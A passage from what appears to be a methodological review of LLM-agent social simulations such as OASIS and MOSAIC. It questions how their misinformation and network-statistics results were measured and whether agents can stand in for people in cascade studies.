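In OASIS, Yang and colleagues wrote four false stories to resemble four real ones and had the same account post both versions to about a million agents. More of the agents' later posts resembled the false stories than the real ones. However, resemblance was measured by similar wording, so a post rejecting a story could count towards its influence. The result agrees with the human data in direction, but that alone does not show that the agents shared false stories for the same reasons as people.

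*MOSAIC* also compared 204 people with agents given their profiles. The average numbers of likes and comments did not differ significantly, though people shared slightly more posts. Participants responded to a fixed set of posts, so the comparison does not test whether agents in the simulated network influence one another as people would.

The network statistics in *MOSAIC* also need careful reading. For a separate run with 161 agents, *MOSAIC* reports 358 follow links and an average degree centrality of 0.1105, which it describes as each agent following 11% of the others. With 161 agents, 358 links would give a centrality of 0.028. The published value exactly matches a network of 81 agents with the same number of links, so the other 80 agents may have had none.

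They also report that engagement with users follows a power law with an exponent of 0.6, lower than the 1.5 to 2.5 usually found on real social networks. But they fitted the exponent to a ranking of users, whereas such ranges normally describe the distribution of users by popularity. Converted to that form, 0.6 becomes 1 + 1/0.6, or about 2.7, just above the usual range.

### Findings about agents and findings about people

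A simulation can be a valid study of agents but a poor model of people. If GPT-4o agents rarely share false posts, that matters to anyone running a platform for such agents. But people behave differently, so the result would be a bad basis for deciding whether Facebook needs to limit false news.

Researchers who substitute agents for people need evidence that the two respond alike in the respect being studied. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), a systematic review, found that researchers rarely deal with this problem adequately. A simulation can match the size of a human cascade even if some agents share too much and others too little, because these errors can cancel out. They may no longer cancel once a researcher removes a hub or adds links.

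*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) uses a better design for studying individual responses, giving each model one participant's profile and exactly the information that participant saw. To test network effects, researchers could combine this design with assigned contacts, as in Centola's health experiment. They would show people and models the same false claim and vary both the number of contacts and how many had shared it. Before simulating any cascade, they would compare how people's and models' responses changed with those two numbers.
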